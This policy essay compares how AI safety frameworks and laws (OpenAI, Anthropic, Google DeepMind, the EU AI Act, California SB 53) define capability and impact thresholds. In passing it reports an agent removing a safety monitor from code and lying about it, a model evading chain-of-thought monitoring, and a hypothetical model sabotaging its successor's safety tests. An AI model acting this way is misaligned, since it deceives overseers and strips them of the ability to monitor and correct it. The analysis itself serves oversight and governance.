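The opposite order is more dangerous. Suppose the companies already depend on a harmless version in 2029, and in 2033 its developer releases an update that can deceive their engineers. The developer might install it in every control room overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to take decades to adopt AI. That delay would protect the grid while the companies were deciding whether to use the first version, but it would not slow an update to a system they already use.

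## How do safety frameworks and laws write their thresholds?

An electricity regulator could turn the joint condition on control-room models into a rule by attaching a duty, such as keeping enough engineers to run the grid by hand. AI developers and lawmakers have already written rules like this, which require a developer to tighten security, report to a government or stop work when its model reaches a stated threshold. A duty tied to what the model can do can begin after a test, while one tied to what the model has done begins only after people have used it.

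### Tasks for hacking, effects for research

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains both kinds of threshold. It sets a High level and a Critical level for each of its three tracked areas. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

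The cybersecurity thresholds mostly list tasks. One way to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. When OpenAI placed Astra at this level in September 2026, it described what the model could do "with the right tools and access".

This wording specifies the task, the tools and the absence of human help, which is most of what a capability statement needs. It omits the budget and the success rate, and doesn't define how many systems count as "many". Meta's pass mark of 75% within ten attempts is one way to fill such a gap. Two teams could disagree about whether a model that broke into three targets out of ten after a week of trying meets the threshold, but they could rerun the trial.

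For self-improvement, by contrast, a model reaches the High level when its "impact" is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. No test of the model alone could establish this, because the impact depends on what the researchers do with it. Fixing the year keeps the threshold from rising as people get used to better tools, just as Karnofsky's list of 2016 jobs did. But few researchers at a leading laboratory probably still work as they did in 2024, so OpenAI has to compare their current work with conditions it can no longer observe.

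The Critical level covers a model capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an ability, that of "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is an effect on OpenAI's own research. The model must produce a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace must continue for several months.

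OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol rates Astra as High for self-improvement and Sol as below High, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI calls Astra the first externally deployed model to reach this level, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier.

The High level of self-improvement offers little protection against a misaligned model, because the framework lists only stronger security controls for it. The High level in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. But in the earlier example of a model that corrupts its successor's safety tests, a research assistant would have a better opportunity than a skilled hacker, even if it were mediocre at hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra was subject to stricter rules because it was at the Critical level in cybersecurity, but a future research model might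 not be at that level.

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wrote in September that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". That sentence describes what models are doing, while the Critical level concerns what a model is capable of. The sentence would still be true if a laboratory had a model capable of fully autonomous RSI and decided not to let it begin. OpenAI probably isn't in that situation today, because its researchers still choose the priorities and correct much of the agents' work.

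### Two and a half years of progress in six months

A critic argued in May 2026 that both indicators for the Critical level come too late. The lagging one requires a fivefold pace "sustainably for several months". If several means six, the laboratory would make

0.5 years × 5 = 2.5 years

of progress, measured at the 2024 pace, before it met the condition. (The critic put the figure at roughly three years.) In OpenAI's own example, a new generation takes four weeks, so six months would produce six or seven generations. If the second of them were dangerous, the laboratory could build four or five more before the indicator required it to stop.

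Even this assumes that the pace jumps to five times its old level overnight. If it climbed steadily over a year instead, it would average three times the 2024 pace. The laboratory would make three years of progress in that year and 2.5 more in the following six months, a total of 5.5 years before it met the condition.

OpenAI has a reason to require a sustained effect, since one lucky discovery could make a single generation of models arrive early. The leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, is supposed to give earlier warning, but it would still come very late, because models could do most of the work of AI research while people remained better at a few parts of it. The framework also specifies no test for this indicator. That is the more serious fault, because OpenAI could fix a late threshold by choosing an easier task.

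The lagging indicator is also hard to measure. The framework doesn't define a generation or explain how to recognize equivalent progress. The research group Epoch AI has estimated how long better algorithms take to double the efficiency of a model's initial training, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If a laboratory measured both its 2024 pace and its present pace with this much uncertainty, and the two errors were independent, a measured fivefold acceleration would correspond to a true one of between about 2 and 11 times. On these figures, a fivefold acceleration would be distinguishable from measurement error, though the critic suspects it might not be. But many recent gains come from later stages of training, which researchers measure even less precisely.

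The critic would replace both indicators with a threshold based on task length. A developer would halt when a model could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, which is about how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a major AI conference. METR already measures models by the length of the tasks they complete. An independent body would judge whether a model had reached the threshold. The critic concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary. It would also be expensive to write and grade enough tasks of that length, and a model might complete two-month programming projects but still choose research questions badly. But testers could apply this threshold before the model had accelerated anything.

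The critic's call for an independent judge is harder to dismiss. The critic found that the GPT-5.5 system card listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but none for self-improvement. OpenAI has since brought in Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will study whether models work covertly against their developers, how well monitoring works, what happens inside models during training, and what OpenAI's alignment tests miss. This work does not include measuring how much the models speed up OpenAI's research.

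### Twice the pace at Anthropic, and two tenses at Google DeepMind

Anthropic's threshold is met when AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. Six months would then bring as much progress as a year at the earlier pace, so the threshold applies much sooner than OpenAI's. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 did not find such an acceleration.

The lower threshold gives a better warning but is harder to verify. With the same measurement errors as before, a measured doubling could reflect a true pace anywhere from 0.9 to 4.5 times the old one, so progress might not have accelerated. Anthropic must also separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. If its progress doubled in a year when it also tripled its computing power, someone would have to estimate how fast it would have progressed without the models' help. A company that wants to release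 a product might be inclined to attribute the speedup to the added computing power.

One threshold in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. This is closer to a capability threshold, because a tester could give the model a new employee's assignments and see which ones it finished, without needing to know how fast the whole company was progressing. But a company can automate junior work without progressing much faster, for example if its senior staff are already short of time to check the results.

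Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has both an impact-defined threshold and a capability-defined one. A model meets the first if it "has been used to" accelerate AI development to a pace substantially faster than historical rates. It meets the second if it *can* fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers trying to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost. An unused model can't meet the first threshold, however capable it is, but it could meet the second as soon as its training ends. Nobody would know that it had until testers tried it on a team's work.

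"Any team" is ambiguous, since it could mean at least one team or every team. The cost limit also makes the threshold depend on the price of computing, as in Karnofsky's jobs criterion. Still, the second threshold gives a much better warning, because Google DeepMind could find that a model had met it and then decide whether to let the model do research at all.

Capability-defined thresholds also suit companies' testing schedules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that companies commonly schedule evaluations at set times, such as before deployment, during training and after deployment. An evaluation at one of these times can show that a model can do a team's work, but to show that research has sped up, a company needs records covering many months, including months before the model existed.

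### A laboratory as a small economy

A company can adopt its own model within weeks, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption elsewhere to take decades. A threshold based on a model's effects inside the company that developed it can therefore be met without that delay, but meeting it still depends on how much the company uses the model.

Suppose a threshold is set at twice a laboratory's old pace of research, and two laboratories have identical copies of a model that makes any researcher who uses it 2.2 times as productive. The first laboratory gives the model to everyone and passes the threshold, because its research runs at 2.2 times the old pace. The second fears sabotage and gives the model to a tenth of its staff, so its research runs at 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.12 times the old pace and it does not pass.

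The second laboratory could reasonably claim that it is less likely to lose track of its own progress, but its managers could remove the restriction in an afternoon. A thief who copied the model would also care only about what it could do. This is a weakness in OpenAI's High level, which requires OpenAI to protect the model from theft but applies only once the model has helped OpenAI enough.

Chips matter as much as staff. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project, and waiting for experiments takes the other 60%. A model that made the coding ten times faster would speed up the project by

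1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) = 1.56 times

and even instant coding would bring this to only 1.67. If the laboratory then bought enough chips to halve the waiting time, the first figure would rise to 2.9, and it would pass the twofold threshold without any change in the model.

This is appropriate for the threat of a runaway acceleration of AI research. OpenAI worries that new capabilities will appear faster than people can find and reduce the risks, and more chips make that more likely. But a measured acceleration is then close to being the first stage of the harm, so it gives little warning. Acceleration is the wrong measure for sabotage, because a model that has sped up research by only 12% may already be editing the tests for its successor.

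### The rewrite that hasn't appeared

Constantin reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the company's systems. OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version by early December. Its November system card for GPT-6.2 still used the High and Critical levels, so there are no new definitions to compare with the old ones.

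OpenAI has changed its practice instead. Its new monitoring system samples every token (a small piece of text the model produces at each step) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because, according to Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Any precaution triggered by a capability threshold can fail this way, because someone has to estimate the capability first. In November, OpenAI added safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

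In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but Astra reached that level before OpenAI had done so. The framework also required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of the work and published safeguards before releasing Astra, which arguably satisfies the rule. But OpenAI decided which safeguards were adequate when it already had a valuable model waiting for release, and outsiders had no earlier standard to check that decision against.

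The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than its competitor. The clause changes neither the threshold nor the finding that a model has crossed it, so it is less than the escape hatch that the critic of May 2026 calls it. But it makes the consequence of crossing the threshold depend on what the least careful competitor does, and OpenAI judges most of the conditions itself.

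In November, Pachocki proposed a different kind of threshold, based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives his figures for log-perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on text from OpenAI's internal code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw striking abilities in hacking and mathematics emerge below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean probability a model gives to the correct next token rises from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76 and about 50% at 0.69.

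A developer can measure perplexity during training, before anyone uses the model, so it could give a very early signal. Pachocki himself lists its main weaknesses. Different developers train and test on different text, perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task, and a model can gain abilities by reasoning at greater length without predicting text any better. A limit at 0.7 might therefore miss a model at 0.75 that reasons for a week. Perplexity is neither a task nor an effect, and no threat requires a particular level of it, so developers can use it to decide when to test but not to replace the tests.

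OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* accepts part of this, proposing perplexity "alongside other evaluations" as a basis for standards shared by companies. To go past the first threshold, developers would have to show that they could still monitor their models. This condition addresses a prerequisite for the threat, since a misaligned model is much easier to stop when people can monitor it well. It may also be hard to meet, because according to thezvi, OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

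### Reach and relative capability in Europe

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Despite the word "impact", this threshold is defined by capability relative to other models. The leading model therefore always meets it, even if every model is harmless, and a dangerous model could in principle fall short of it because other models are more capable.

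In practice, the Act classifies models mainly by how much computation their training used. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if that total exceeds 10^25 operations. A developer can predict when training will pass this threshold, so the presumption works very early. For example, 100,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would pass it in about three days. However, the threshold doesn't measure what the model learned, and a developer may argue that its model doesn't deserve the classification.

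The Act also defines systemic risk by its effects. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The European Commission can also classify a model below the computing limit as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the model's size, training data, autonomy, available tools and number of users. The Act presumes a high market impact once a developer makes the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

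The user criterion suits threats that work through society's reliance on AI, although the number of users doesn't show how easily they could stop using the model. The criterion doesn't help assess a model that has never been used outside its developer.

The Act is weakest on internal use. Its duties generally begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, and its introductory text excludes purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether this exclusion covers a model that writes the code for a product. Once the duties apply, the developer must also consider risks that arise during development. A model prepared for sale would therefore get some scrutiny of that period, but a model that a company kept for its own research might get none.

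The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more useful to a tester. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, and may add other measures, such as a model's inclinations. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. Each company decides where to set its own tiers.

OpenAI used this freedom in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet the European and Californian rules. The new framework copies much of its cybersecurity wording from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach. It also has three tiers for loss of control, most of them exploratory.

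A model is in the second tier if its "impact is broadly equivalent to an expert human" carrying out complex, sustained tasks, and if it can reliably evade detection. OpenAI uses the word "impact" again, but the word matters less than what someone would have to observe. Here the examples are things testers could try, such as having the model complete a complex software project or hide a flaw in code that experts then fail to find.

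The third tier requires a model to outperform top human experts on most complex projects and to be so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. A model that could evade every monitor but worked only as well as an ordinary expert would stay in the second tier, even though sabotage requires stealth but not superior skill. This much stealth is also hard to confirm, because the better a model hides, the less its monitors will see. Testers can get around this by telling the model to hide a particular flaw and checking whether monitors who don't know about the flaw can find it.

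OpenAI applies these processes to models it has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. The Preparedness Framework is broader and covers any internal agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability.

### Compute, revenue and harm in California

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) goes further on internal use. It applies to developers of models whose training, including later modifications, used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send the state summaries of those assessments, normally every three months, even for models they never release.

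But the act counts a developer as large only if it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year, so scrutiny of a developer's private models depends on sales of its public ones. A new company that raised $5 billion, trained a model with 10^27 operations and sold nothing wouldn't have to send those summaries, even if its model were more capable than any on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic earn far too much to be exempt.

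The California act defines catastrophic risk by harm, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The act's harm threshold is far lower than the one for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

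A tester can't measure either figure in a model. The act therefore requires large developers to publish the capability thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose such a risk. This means the law defines the harm but lets each company define the prerequisite, which avoids circularity. Companies can also revise their thresholds faster than legislators can revise a statute. A company that chose a very high threshold would have to disclose it, but the act doesn't set a maximum.

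The act also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most of the kinds it lists involve harm that has already happened. They include a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a theft of model weights or a loss of control that has killed or injured someone. The breach of Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would be hard to fit into these categories. The remaining kind is much more useful as a warning. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it. This looks like such deception, though lawyers could dispute whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

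Older laws can apply without any threshold for AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, and argues that the July attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. If a court agrees, a developer could be liable for how it handled a model that had not reached any framework's threshold. But lawsuits usually come after the damage, so they encourage caution without specifying which abilities to test for.

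The table lists the thresholds in the frameworks and laws, including the perplexity limits that OpenAI has only proposed.

| Threshold | Kind | When someone could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | Capability | In tests before any practical use |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | Impact inside the laboratory | After researchers have worked with the model |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement, leading indicator | Capability | In tests, once someone has specified them |
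| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement, lagging indicator | Impact inside the laboratory | Several months after research reaches five times its 2024 pace |
| Anthropic, twofold acceleration | Impact inside the laboratory | After the acceleration has lasted, and only by estimating AI's share of it |
| Google DeepMind, "has been used to" accelerate | Impact inside the laboratory | After research has sped up |
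| Google DeepMind, can automate a team | Capability, with a cost limit | In tests before the model joins the research |
| OpenAI, proposed perplexity limits | Proxy for capability | During training |
| EU, high-impact capabilities | Capability relative to other models, presumed from compute | The compute before training ends, the capabilities in tests |
| EU, 10,000 business users | Reach | After release |
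| EU Code of Practice, risk tiers | Mainly capability | In each company's own tests |
| California, frontier model | Compute | Before training ends |
| California, large developer | Revenue | After a year of sales |
| California, catastrophic risk | Foreseeable harm | When a developer assesses the risk, if it foresees the route |
| California, critical safety incident | Mostly harm, with deception as the exception | After the incident |
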